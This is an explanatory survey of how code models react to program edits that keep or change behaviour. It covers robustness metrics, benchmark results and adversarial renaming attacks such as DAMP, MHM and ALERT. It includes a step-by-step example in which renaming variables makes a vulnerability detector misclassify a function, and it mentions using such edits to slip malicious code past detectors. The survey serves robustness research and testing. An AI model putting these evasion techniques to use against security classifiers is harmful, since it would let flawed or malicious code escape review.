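# How code models respond to edits that keep or change a program's meaning, and the role of spurious correlations in training data

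## What does it mean to edit a program without changing what it does?

A code model is a neural network that reads or writes program code. Code models include small classifiers that label a function as safe or unsafe and the large language models behind programming assistants. One way to find out what such a model has learned is to edit a program and compare the model's answers before and after. Some edits, such as renaming a variable, leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Others change it, sometimes through a single character, as when `<` becomes `>`. If a model's answers depend on what programs do, they should stay the same after the first kind of edit and change after the second. If they depend on surface patterns that happened to correlate with the right answers in the training data, they may do the reverse.

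A fair test needs a definition of "behaviour", some assurance that each edit keeps or changes that behaviour as labelled, and a way to decide the right answer after the edit, which depends on the task.

### The tasks

In code generation, the model receives an English description of a function, usually with the function's name and parameters, and writes the body. In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) judged the result with unit tests, which call the function on known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected values. Code completion is the same task, except that part of the function is already written. Wang and colleagues made completion prompts by including the first half of a reference solution.

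Other tasks concern code that already exists. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024) used three of them in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code*. In code summarisation, the model writes a short description of what a function does. In method naming, it suggests a suitable name for the function. In output prediction, it works out what the function returns on a given input without running it. Output prediction is popular in this literature because it has one right answer, which anyone can obtain by running the program. Summaries and names have many acceptable answers, which causes problems discussed below.

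In vulnerability detection, the model predicts whether a function contains a security flaw. A common dataset, Devign, has 27,318 C and C++ functions from open-source projects, each labeled vulnerable or non-vulnerable.

In issue repair, the largest task, a coding agent receives a whole repository and a bug report and must produce a patch. The agent is a language model inside a program that lets it search files, run commands and make changes. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, counted a patch as a success if the tests that had failed because of the bug now passed and the tests that had passed before still did.

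Some researchers skip these practical tasks and ask models about the edit itself. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) showed models two versions of a short Python program and asked whether they would produce the same output on every input.

### Behavioural equivalence

Mahmud and colleagues define two programs as behaviourally equivalent if, on every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same exception (the error signal that stops normal execution), and have the same effects on the outside world, such as files written or messages sent. If one of them halts, the other must halt too. A meaning-preserving edit, which papers often call a "semantics-preserving transformation", turns a program into an equivalent one. A meaning-changing edit produces a program that behaves differently on at least one input.

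This definition does not cover speed or memory use. An edit that makes a program ten times slower still counts as meaning-preserving, as long as the program finishes.

Compiler researchers use a looser definition, because languages such as C leave the result of some operations undefined. *Combining Small-Step and Big-Step Semantics to Verify Loop Optimizations* (2026) describes a program's behaviour as a trace of observable events plus an outcome. A rewritten program must reproduce the trace up to the point where the original hits undefined behaviour, and may do anything after that. This definition suits compilers but would be awkward for vulnerability detection, since many vulnerabilities in C, such as writing past the end of a buffer, are themselves undefined behaviour. A rewrite could satisfy the definition and still remove the flaw, which would change the correct label.

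A short function makes the two kinds of edit concrete. This one, adapted from an example by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, adds up the even numbers in a list:

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total += 0
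    return total
```

Here is the body of the loop after each of four edits:

```python
# Renaming (total becomes x7 throughout the function)
        if n % 2 == 0:
            x7 += n
        else:
            x7 += 0

# If/else swap
        if not (n % 2 == 0):
            total += 0
        else:
            total += n

# Negated condition
        if not (n % 2 == 0):
            total += n
        else:
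            total += 0

# Changed operator
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total -= n
        else:
            total += 0
```

| Edit | Correct output for `f([1, 2, 3, 4])` | Equivalent to the original? | A correct summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | – | Adds the even numbers |
| Renaming | 6 | Yes | Adds the even numbers |
| If/else swap | 6 | Yes | Adds the even numbers |
| Negated condition | 4 | No | Adds the odd numbers |
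| Changed operator | −6 | No | Subtracts the even numbers from zero |

The if/else swap and the negated condition begin with the same line, but only the swap exchanges the two branches. A model therefore cannot get both right by treating the word `not` as a sign of changed behaviour.

### The right response depends on the question

When a model predicts a program's output, renaming local variables must never change the prediction, because their names play no part in computing the output. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) makes the general point that renaming changes a model's input but not the evidence that determines the answer. It also acknowledges that names are useful signals. Programmers choose names to convey intent, and the names are usually accurate but not guaranteed to be.

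The answers to other questions depend partly on the names. A model that rates readability should give the function a lower score after `total` is renamed `x7`. A model that suggests a name for the function may reasonably propose `sum_even` when it sees `total` and `add_evens` when it does not. Nguyen and colleagues report that one model, MagicCoder, named a function `isPalindromeAndSumLessThen`, then named it `isSymmetric` after an edit that only reordered the parameters. They count this as a failure of robustness, but the better reason to call it a failure is that the second name leaves out half of what the function checks. If the model had switched between two equally good names, it would be hard to see what it had done wrong.

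Meaning-changing edits need similar care, because they don't always change the right answer. For example, given the input `[1, 3, 4]`, the original function above returns 4, the only even number, and the version with the negated condition returns 1 + 3, which is also 4. A model that predicts 4 both times is correct both times. Vulnerability labels don't always change either. Negating the check that keeps an index inside an array probably introduces a vulnerability, but negating the check that decides whether to print a progress message probably does not.

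For generation, completion and issue repair, the correct response to a meaning-preserving edit is any code that passes the same tests. Mahmud and colleagues therefore did not edit any test files, so that the standard of success stayed fixed.

### The usual edits, and when they go wrong

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 94 meaning-preserving edits from 28 publications. The most common is variable renaming, which 25 of the 28 use. Twelve publications add dead code, which never runs or has no effect, ten add an unused variable, and nine turn `for` loops into `while` loops. Many other edits appear in only one or two papers. In a smaller tally in *Auto-SPT* (2025), ten of eleven earlier works use renaming. Much of this research on robustness is therefore about robustness to renaming.

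The list of meaning-changing edits is shorter. Nguyen and colleagues negate a condition, delete an `if` so that its body always runs, replace one arithmetic operator with another, or delete the line that defines a variable. Saghatchian and colleagues exchange `+` with `-` and `and` with `or`, reverse comparisons, and change a `True` to a `False`. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) makes each edit in two versions, one that preserves the program's meaning and one that doesn't. When renaming a variable, the correct version changes every occurrence, while the incorrect version misses one. When inverting a true/false variable, only the correct version adjusts every later use of it. A model therefore can't tell from the type of edit alone whether the meaning has changed.

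Whether an edit preserves meaning often depends on the code around it, as the following table shows.

| Edit | Changes behaviour when |
|---|---|
| Rename a variable or parameter | Other code refers to the old name, or the program inspects its own names while running |
| Swap the operands of `+` | The operands are strings or lists, for which order matters |
| Swap if/else branches | The negation covers only part of the condition; in C, `!n % 2 == 0` negates `n` alone |
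| Turn `for` into `while` | A `continue` statement skips the line that advances the counter |
| Add an unused variable | The function lists its own local variables |
| Add an unused method | The class inspects or restricts its own contents |
| Reorder parameters | Some caller still passes its arguments in the old order |

Several of these conditions come from Mahmud and colleagues, who had to edit whole repositories. They point out that a self-contained function is easier to edit safely because all the relevant names and callers are in view. In a repository, one edited variant may contain thousands of changes, so a rule that fails only in rare cases will fail somewhere. Their tools skip any place where they cannot establish from the code that the edit is safe. For instance, before swapping the operands of a `+`, the tool must infer that both have a type for which order does not matter.

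### Checking that an edit preserves behaviour

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible. Researchers have only partial checks, and each misses some cases.

Proof is the strongest way to show that an edit preserves a program's behaviour. Work on verified compilers, including the study of loop optimisations above, proves that a particular rewrite always preserves behaviour in a formally defined language. Such proofs take a lot of work, and the robustness studies discussed here use easier methods.

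One can check a renaming by comparing syntax trees, which represent a program's grammatical structure with an operation at each node and its arguments below. After parsing both versions, one replaces the variables in each with numbered placeholders in order of first appearance. If the trees then match, the versions differ only in names and layout. This check doesn't work for edits that alter structure, such as the if/else swap, which produces a different tree but an equivalent program. A match can also mislead when names matter outside the function. *CodeCrash* (2025) renames through the syntax tree, and one of its examples has a test that calls `minimumCost(s = '0011')`. Renaming the parameter `s` would break that call, so the benchmark rewrites the test too and runs every edited program before showing it to a model.

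The most common check is to run a test suite before and after the edit. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska define an edit as meaning-preserving if the new program still passes its test suite. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 edits, one at a time, at every suitable place in three large Python projects with roughly 10,000 to 20,000 tests each, and every test gave the same result as before. This is good evidence that the edits preserve meaning, but, as they note, only for the behavior the tests cover. They did not repeat the check on each of the edited repositories in their experiments, and relied instead on the individual edits being safe.

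A failing test proves that an edit changed a program's behaviour, but passing tests don't prove that it didn't, because an untested input might reveal a difference. Saghatchian and colleagues therefore kept a supposedly preserving edit in their dataset only if the edited program passed every test, and a supposedly changing edit only if it failed at least one, so they discarded altered programs whose alteration the tests never reached. They also wrote an extra edge-case test for each of eight programs whose suites lacked one. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) applies the same filter to editing rules, discarding any automatically generated rule that changes the behaviour of even one trial program.

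How much checking an edited program needs depends on the task. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, ran each edited program only on the input from the original benchmark question. This is weak evidence that the edited program is equivalent to the original, but it is enough for grading an output prediction, because the model has to predict the result only on that input. The same check would be far too weak for vulnerability detection, where the flaw may appear only on an untested input.

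People can also check by hand whether an edit preserves meaning. Wang and colleagues showed each pair of original and edited prompts to five annotators, and a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved for 90% of the pairs. Their edits include typing errors and paraphrases in the English description, where equivalence is a matter of judgement.

Hort and colleagues got a much worse result when they tried to reuse published edits on the C and C++ functions in Devign. They applied each of 39 edits, read up to 20 of the resulting functions, and had to reject 23 of the edits because they changed the program's behaviour. The edits came from a set of 28 publications, of which 19 shared their code, seven of those could handle C or C++, and four of those seven offered more than one edit. Those four supplied all 39.

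One of their examples is an edit that moves a variable's declaration into the loop that uses it. The original code declares `i` once and then uses it in two loops. The edited code declares `i` inside the first loop, which leaves it undeclared in the second. In another case, a renaming tool did not account for functions that contain assembly code.

The 59% figure does not mean that 59% of edited programs in the literature are broken. Hort and colleagues rejected an edit if they found it going wrong, and they ran some of the tools on code the tools were not designed for. An edit that failed on their functions may therefore have worked on the data in the original paper. The 16 edits that survived may also be unsound. If an edit goes wrong in one function out of twenty, a random sample of 20 functions will contain no bad case about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

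An edit that is meant to preserve a program's behavior but changes it by mistake can make a model look worse than it is. If the edit introduces a real defect and the model changes its verdict from safe to unsafe, the new verdict is correct, but the experimenter records a failure of robustness. Studies that ran or inspected their edited programs therefore deserve more weight than those that trusted the editing tool to preserve behavior.

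### Robustness, sensitivity and flips

Robustness is the degree to which a model's answer stays the same, or stays correct, under meaning-preserving edits. Sensitivity is the degree to which the answer changes as it should under meaning-changing ones. Nguyen and colleagues turn both into formulas. Let oᵢ be the model's answer on program i, let oᵢ′ be its answer on the edited version, and let sim be a measure of similarity between 0 and 1. Over n programs:

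Robustness = (1/n) × Σ sim(oᵢ, oᵢ′), with meaning-preserving edits

Sensitivity = (1/n) × Σ [1 − sim(oᵢ, oᵢ′)], with meaning-changing edits

A good model scores close to 1 on both. For output prediction, sim is 1 if the two predicted values are equal and 0 otherwise. For method names, it can be an exact match or the overlap between the names' words. For summaries, it is the similarity between the vectors that represent the two texts.

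Robustness alone is a poor measure of a code model. A model that answers "6" to every output-prediction question has a perfect robustness score of 1, because its answer never changes. It is also useless, which shows in its sensitivity of 0. A model that answers with a new random number each time has sensitivity near 1 but robustness near 0.

GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model, comes close to the constant model, answering "not equivalent" for nearly every pair. Saghatchian and colleagues found that it was right on 99.33% of the non-equivalent pairs and 11.64% of the equivalent ones. It would have looked excellent if tested only on programs with changed behaviour, but its overall accuracy was 55.49% on a set with equal numbers of both kinds.

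Even together, the two formulas don't measure correctness, because they compare the model's answers only with each other. A model that predicts 10 for the example function before and after renaming, because it adds up all the numbers, counts as robust although it is wrong both times. A model whose prediction changes from 6 to 17 when the condition is negated gets a full sensitivity score, although the correct answer is then 4. On the input `[1, 3, 4]`, the correct answer stays at 4 after the negation, so a model that answers correctly both times gets a lower sensitivity score. Spiess and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining robustness as consistently *correct* prediction.

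Once correctness enters, the natural thing to report is accuracy before and after the edit. But averages hide movement. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and that after a renaming the results look like this:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before the edit** | 55 | 15 |
| **Wrong before the edit** | 15 | 15 |

Accuracy is 70% both before and after the renaming, but the result changes on 30 of the 100 questions. Each of these changes is a flip, meaning that the answer to a single test item goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after an edit. A paper that reported only the two accuracy figures would miss the flips and conclude that renaming has no effect. Flips from wrong to right don't count in the model's favor, because the renaming changed nothing relevant to the question.

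Wang and colleagues designed a measure called Robust Relative for this case. In its simplest form, it is the number of flips in both directions divided by the number of items, here (15 + 15)/100, or 30%. Their other measures are based on the worst case. They make several edited versions of each prompt, five in the main experiments, and Robust Pass counts a prompt as solved only if the model succeeds on all of them. With one edited version per prompt, as in the table, Robust Pass would be 70% and would not show the flips.

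Hort and colleagues saw a similar near-cancellation when they tested two small vulnerability detectors with the 16 edits that had passed inspection. The edits changed the predicted label in 49% of cases, about as often as if the detectors had guessed at random. The label went from vulnerable to non-vulnerable in 25% of cases and the other way in 24%. These figures don't show how many answers became right or wrong, but because there are only two labels and the true answer stayed the same, every change either corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong.

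Flips can also happen by chance, because many language models choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each item on each attempt, two attempts at the *unedited* program will disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of the items, which is more than the 30% in the table. Wang and colleagues removed the randomness by having the models always choose the most likely next token. Mahmud and colleagues left it on and compared the success rate over 20 attempts at each original repository with the success rate over one attempt at each of 20 edited versions. Even then, the difference on a single bug report had to be at least about 25 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

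## How do researchers find harmless edits that change a model's answer?

Even a short function has too many equivalent versions to try them all. If it has ten places to edit, and each can take any of 10,000 names, there are about 2.5 × 10²² ways to edit five of those places. Researchers therefore use information from the model to decide which edit to try next. They are looking for an adversarial edit, which is an edit that preserves the program's meaning and is chosen because it makes a particular model fail.

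The search methods differ mainly in how much access to the model they need. In a white-box attack, the researcher has the model's weights and can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the researcher can only submit programs and read the answers, usually with the model's confidence in each.

### Following the gradient

*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) introduced a white-box method called DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs). In ordinary training, the loss measures a network's error on an example, and the gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights and lower the loss. DAMP keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input program instead.

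A variable name is not a number, so DAMP represents it as a list with one entry for every name in the model's vocabulary. The entry for the current name is 1 and all the others are 0. To push the model towards a chosen wrong answer y_bad, DAMP updates this list v:

v′ = v − η ∇ᵥJ(θ, c, y_bad)

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, c the program and η the step size. The new name is the one with the largest entry in v′. Suppose the vocabulary held only `array`, `items`, `ttypes` and `count`, and the variable is now called `array`, so that v = (1, 0, 0, 0). If the gradient is (0.4, 0.1, −1.9, −0.3) and η is 1, then v′ = (0.6, −0.1, 1.9, 0.3), and the next name to try is `ttypes`. The researcher renames the variable, runs the model, and repeats the step if the answer is not yet y_bad. If any wrong answer will do, the researcher instead changes v in the direction that raises the loss of the correct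 answer.

The numbers above are invented, but the name `ttypes` comes from a real case. The model code2vec, which predicts a Java method's name from its body, correctly named a sorting method `sort` with 98.54% confidence. When Yefet and colleagues renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, code2vec predicted `contains` with 99.97% confidence. They could also leave the existing code unchanged and search for the name of an unused variable to add. Adding `int upperhexdigits;` to the same method changed the prediction to `escape`.

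When code2vec had named a method correctly, renaming one variable changed the predicted name 94% of the time, and adding one unused variable changed it 78% of the time.

A much simpler attack in the same paper helps explain why this works. It uses the training data but no gradient. For a given wrong answer, it picks the variable name with the largest share of its training-data appearances in methods with that answer. It beat DAMP at renaming variables for four of ten randomly chosen wrong answers. It succeeded 91% of the time when the target was `mergeFrom`, so for that answer at least, code2vec had learned a shortcut that can be found by counting names in the training data. For `isEmpty`, it succeeded less than 2% of the time, compared with 21% for DAMP, so counts of single names do not explain all the successful renamings that DAMP finds.

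DAMP is limited because it needs the model's weights. Yefet and colleagues suggest that an attacker without the weights could train an imitation model on the target's answers and attack the imitation. But in their experiments, they found no significant evidence that an edit found on one model also works on another trained on the same data. According to *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023), DAMP also cannot attack later models such as CodeBERT, a language model pre-trained on code and English, because these models encode their input differently.

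### Choosing where to edit

DAMP makes a single edit. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) considered an adversary who can apply k transformations from a fixed list in sequence. They used gradients to choose the new names, but picked the transformations and their locations at random. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, searched for the locations as well as the names.

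They write the program as a series of tokens P. A list z has a 1 at each place to be edited and a 0 everywhere else, and a second list u holds the replacement for each place. The edited program is then:

P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u, with at most k places edited

The attack replaces a token where z is 1 and keeps the original where z is 0, changing all occurrences of a variable together. It searches for the z and u that most degrade the model's prediction.

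Gradient steps don't work directly on lists of zeros and ones, so Srikant and colleagues temporarily allow fractions. They improve z with u fixed, then u with z fixed, and finally use the fractions as probabilities to draw an actual edit. They also found that the loss changes erratically as the edit changes, which makes the gradient unreliable, so they smooth the loss by averaging it over ten slightly shifted points.

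They targeted a network that predicts the names of Python functions, and tested it on functions it had named correctly. The table gives the share of words in the predicted names that went from right to wrong.

| Search method | 1 place edited | 5 places edited |
|---|---|---|
| Random place, optimised name | 19.9% | 37.5% |
| Optimised place and name | 23.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with smoothing | 30.3% | 51.7% |

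The paper presents the choice of location as its central idea, and it does help, but smoothing added more in both columns.

Besides renaming, the attack can insert a `print` statement with an arbitrary string, which the paper treats as harmless. In a toy example, renaming a variable to `world` and inserting `print("set")` changed the predicted name to `delete`. That prediction is wrong, since the added statement doesn't make the function delete anything. But it does make the program print an extra word, so the edit changes behaviour under the strict definition of equivalence used by Mahmud and colleagues, and it would be a poor choice for a test that involves the program's output.

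### Searching without the weights

In *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked classifiers that sort programs by what they do. Their method, MHM, needs only the model's answers and confidence scores. It picks a variable, draws a new name at random from a large fixed collection, decides whether to keep the change, and then repeats these steps on the resulting program.

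The decision follows the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard statistical method for sampling from complicated distributions. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020), which applies the rule to English text, gives its general form. A move from x to x′ is accepted with probability:

α = min{1, π(x′) g(x | x′) / [π(x) g(x′ | x)]}

Here π measures how desirable a version is, and g is the probability of proposing one version from the other. If every name is equally likely to be proposed, the g terms cancel. If π is the probability that the model assigns to a wrong answer, the search always keeps a renaming that raises π from 0.20 to 0.30 and has a 50% chance of keeping one that lowers it from 0.20 to 0.10. Keeping some unhelpful changes lets the search move past versions that no single renaming can improve.

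MHM takes its new names from a fixed collection, so they can look absurd. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) shows a C function in which MHM renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The paper's own method, ALERT, renamed it to `queue`, which also changed the model's answer.

ALERT generates candidate names by hiding parts of the old name and having a pre-trained code model fill them in. It keeps the 30 candidates that the model represents as most similar to the original. The attack is black-box in that it doesn't need the target's weights, though it does use the public model from which the target was built.

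### A renaming search, step by step

The following example applies ALERT's procedure to a short C function, with invented confidences and only three candidates per variable. The function returns an array element after checking that the position is valid:

```c
int read_at(int *buf, int len, int pos) {
    if (pos < 0 || pos >= len) return -1;
    return buf[pos];
}
```

Assume that `len` is the true length of the array. A vulnerability detector correctly classifies the function as safe, with confidence 0.80.

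ALERT begins by working out which variable matters most to the model. It replaces each occurrence of a name with an "unknown" marker, one at a time, and records how far the confidence in the correct answer falls. It then adds up the falls for each variable:

| Variable | Fall at each occurrence | Total |
|---|---|---|
| `pos` | 0.05, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.17 |
| `buf` | 0.04, 0.08 | 0.12 |
| `len` | 0.02, 0.07 | 0.09 |

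The largest single fall belongs to `buf`, but `pos` comes first because it occurs four times and a renaming changes all four.

The search now tries the candidates for `pos`. Confidence in "safe" is 0.78 with `index`, 0.71 with `i` and 0.62 with `offset`. None of these falls below 0.5, so the answer hasn't changed. The search keeps `offset`, the most damaging name, and moves on to `buf`. With `data` the confidence is 0.60, with `src` it is 0.55, and with `ptr` it is 0.44. The detector now classifies this function as vulnerable:

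```c
int read_at(int *ptr, int len, int offset) {
    if (offset < 0 || offset >= len) return -1;
    return ptr[offset];
}
```

The bounds check is intact and the function behaves as before. The search didn't need to rename `len`, and it took 15 queries to the model: one for the original, eight for the occurrences and six for the candidates.

This greedy search picks the best name for one variable before looking at the next, so it can miss names that work better in combination. For example, `i` might lower the model's confidence less than `offset` on its own, but more when another variable is renamed `data`. If the greedy search fails, ALERT uses a genetic search, which keeps a population of renamings. The starting population contains one renaming for each variable, using the best name the greedy search found for it. The algorithm then creates new renamings by combining parts of two existing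 ones or changing one name at random, and keeps those that lower the model's confidence most.

Yang and colleagues tested ALERT on versions of CodeBERT trained for particular tasks. On vulnerability detection with Devign, the greedy stage changed the answer for 49% of the functions the model had classified correctly, and the genetic stage raised this to 54%. MHM, restricted to the same natural-looking candidates, reached 36%. On clone detection, where the model decides whether two Java methods do the same thing, ALERT succeeded on 28%.

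The difference between the two tasks may partly reflect accuracy. The vulnerability detector was right only 64% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so many of its correct answers were probably only narrowly correct, while the clone detector was right 97% of the time. But high accuracy on unedited code offered little protection in a third task, identifying a program's author. The model for that task was 90% accurate, yet ALERT changed its answer in 36% of cases. When Yang and colleagues built the same classifier on GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT that also uses the flow of data through a program, ALERT succeeded in 61% of cases.

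These percentages depend heavily on the experiment. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) reports an average success rate of 20% for ALERT over three tasks, while Yang and colleagues had averaged 39% on CodeBERT and 49% on GraphCodeBERT. Another method, GraphCodeAttack, automatically finds code patterns that influence a model's decisions and uses them to alter the program's structure. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, reports that GraphCodeAttack's success rate averaged 84% across the same two models.

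### Searched edits and random edits

A successful search proves that some harmless edit changes the model's answer, but a failed search proves very little, because a better one might have succeeded. ALERT's genetic stage, for example, finds such edits where its greedy stage fails. An attack's success rate is therefore a lower bound on how often the model fails in the worst case. Estimating how often the model would fail if a programmer happened to rename something requires a different test, with edits chosen without looking at the model's answers.

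Two of the papers above compared their searches with random choices on the same models. The table shows how often each method changed a correct answer. For the name predictor, the figures are again shares of words.

| Model and edit | Random | Searched |
|---|---|---|
| code2vec, rename one variable | 65.9% | 94.0% |
| code2vec, add one unused variable | 45.1% | 78.2% |
| GGNN, rename one variable | 3.8% | 42.0% |
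| GNN-FiLM, rename one variable | 4.4% | 16.5% |
| Name predictor, edit one place | 0% | 30.3% |
| Name predictor, edit five places | 0% | 51.7% |

GGNN and GNN-FiLM are networks that represent a program as a graph. Their task was to choose the right variable for a gap in C# code from at most about five candidates. The first four rows come from Yefet and colleagues and the last two from Srikant and colleagues.

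The high code2vec figures for random edits overstate how often a single random edit changes a prediction, because Yefet and colleagues gave the random method several tries at each prediction, as many as DAMP. The zeros in the last two rows seem too low. An exact zero over 2,800 functions, even with five random edits in each, is hard to reconcile with the other results from the period. Srikant and colleagues conclude that random transformations have little effect, but I would not generalise from this result.

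Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, did without a search altogether. They applied six kinds of edit to Java methods, including renaming a variable to `var0` or similar, reordering independent statements and exchanging `for` and `while` loops. Then they counted how often the predicted method name changed:

Prediction change = (edited methods with a different prediction / all edited methods) × 100

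This measure also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy or count as flips, so it isn't comparable with an attack's success rate. In one case, code2vec correctly predicted `compareTo` for a method with a parameter called `other`, but predicted `getCount` after the parameter was renamed `var0`.

Rabin and colleagues tested code2vec, a related model called code2seq, and GGNN, each trained on three datasets. All three models were sensitive to the edits, even to small ones such as renaming. GGNN, which receives information about how data and control flow through the program, was less sensitive than the two models that rely on syntax trees alone. Larger training sets helped in most cases.

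### The worst of several random edits

Robust Pass, the worst-case measure from *ReCode*, falls between random testing and a full search. Wang and colleagues generate the s edited versions of each prompt at random, without using the model to choose them. They avoided adversarial searches because these take more computing time and make it harder to keep the edits natural.

The measure extends pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes the tests. For each edited prompt, the model makes n attempts. Attempt number i counts as robust only if it is correct on all s versions. If rc(x) is the number of robust attempts for problem x, then:

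Robust Pass = average over x of [1 − C(n − rc(x), k) / C(n, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that none of k attempts, drawn at random from the n, is robust.

Suppose a problem has three edited versions and the model makes four attempts at each:

| Attempt | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Yes |
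| 2 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | No |
| 3 | Wrong | Correct | Correct | No |
| 4 | Correct | Correct | Wrong | No |

Only one of the four attempts is robust, so for k = 1 the score is 1 − 3/4, or 25%. For k = 2 it is 1 − C(3, 2)/C(4, 2) = 1 − 3/6, or 50%. But the model solves each version 75% of the time. If it also solved the original 75% of the time, the edits would have made the problem no harder, and the low score would come entirely from requiring three successes in a row.

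The main experiments by Wang and colleagues had no such randomness, but the score still cannot rise as s grows, because each extra version is another chance to fail. They recommend s = 5 as a compromise between the amount of computation and the strength of the test.

CodeGen-16B-mono, the strongest model tested, correctly completed 57.1% of the half-written functions in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. Under edits to the code's syntax, its robust score was 3.8%. The syntax category has six kinds of edit, including dead code and three ways of renaming a variable, with five versions of each. The model gets no credit for a problem if it fails any of these 30 trials, so the score doesn't mean it failed on 96% of the edited prompts.

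Whether larger CodeGen models were more robust depended on the measure. From the 2-billion-parameter model to the 16-billion-parameter one, the average robust score rose from 17.4% to 21.7%, but the share of problems with a flip in either direction also rose, from 27.9% to 35.9%.

The worst-of-s measure has stayed in use longer than the models it was designed for. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) applies it to a system that translates C into Rust.

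### Would anyone write this code?

One objection is that many of these edits would never occur in practice. No programmer would call a buffer `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, and a reviewer would probably reject the change. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 21.7% of patches in the Eclipse and Mozilla projects were rejected for bad names or for breaking coding conventions. A model that fails only on such code may still serve its users well.

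How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone trying to slip malicious code past a detector may not care how the code looks, unless a person will also read it. A strange name can also still help show what a model has learned. The bounds check in the example above works whatever the array is called, so if the model's verdict changes with the name, the model wasn't relying on the check alone. The objection matters most when people use attack results to predict everyday reliability.

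Some edits that look artificial, such as renaming a variable to `var0`, produce patterns that are quite common in real code. Rabin and colleagues found more than 75,000 Java classes on GitHub that use that name.

Yang and colleagues asked four experienced programmers to rate how natural the new names looked in 100 short C functions, on a scale from 1 to 5, without telling them which method had produced the names. ALERT's names averaged close to 4, and those from the original MHM about 2. So the search can succeed with names that people find acceptable, although *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* found a trade-off between how natural an attack's edits are and how often they work. Acceptable names can still be inaccurate. A queue is a particular kind of data structure, so a programmer who reads `queue` where the code has a plain buffer could be misled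 as well.

Annotators for *ReCode* rated prompts from 0 (not natural) to 1 (natural). Unedited prompts scored 0.92 on average, and edited ones 0.75 or 0.80, depending on the dataset. Most of the drop came from typing errors and random capitals. The formatting edits are much more ordinary. They add blank lines, swap tabs and spaces, split a long line or turn a function's description into comments. On HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, they still reduced CodeGen-16B-mono's score from 54.9% to 35.4% on the worst-case measure.

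## How much do meaning-preserving edits hurt current models and coding agents?

Most of the attacks described above targeted small networks trained for a single task. More recent studies test large language models, including several released in late 2025 and 2026. These studies don't search for damaging edits, so they are better evidence of everyday reliability than of the worst case. The performance drops they report range from zero to more than 20 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and sometimes the wording of the question.

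### Output prediction

Spiess and colleagues tested 14 models on CRUXEval, a public benchmark of 800 short Python functions, each with an input. They made two edited versions of the benchmark. In the first, they restructured the code by swapping operands, exchanging blocks, turning `for` loops into `while` loops and adding dead code. In the second, they replaced every identifier with a random name from 50 popular Python projects, favouring the most common names, so the new names looked ordinary but had nothing to do with the function.

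| Model | Original | Restructured | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6% | 57.9% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 66.1% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 22.5% | 27.5% | 16.0% |

The last three rows are open models, and most of the eleven open models in the study lost only a few points. GPT-5.2, the outlier, matched Gemini 3 Pro on the original programs but lost about 23 points under either kind of edit. It fell behind GPT-5 Nano, an older and cheaper model from the same company.

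In a separate test, Spiess and colleagues kept the programs the same and changed the inputs. For 684 of the functions, they generated ten new inputs by mutating the original one. The right answer may change with the input, so this doesn't measure robustness in the sense used so far, but a model that can work out what a function does should do about as well on new inputs as on the original. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 99.1% of the original inputs and 99.4% of the new ones, and GPT-5 Nano was right on about 97% of both. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.1% to 79.6%.

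They also introduce a stricter measure, which gives credit for a program only if the model is right on all of its inputs. Over a set of programs P, with n inputs each:

PSR = (1/|P|) × Σ over programs of Π over inputs of 1[correct]

Program-level Strict Robustness (PSR) multiplies together the 1[correct] terms for a program's predictions. Each term is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a single error makes the program's product 0. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.2%, GPT-5 Nano 82.8% and GPT-5.2 56.1%.

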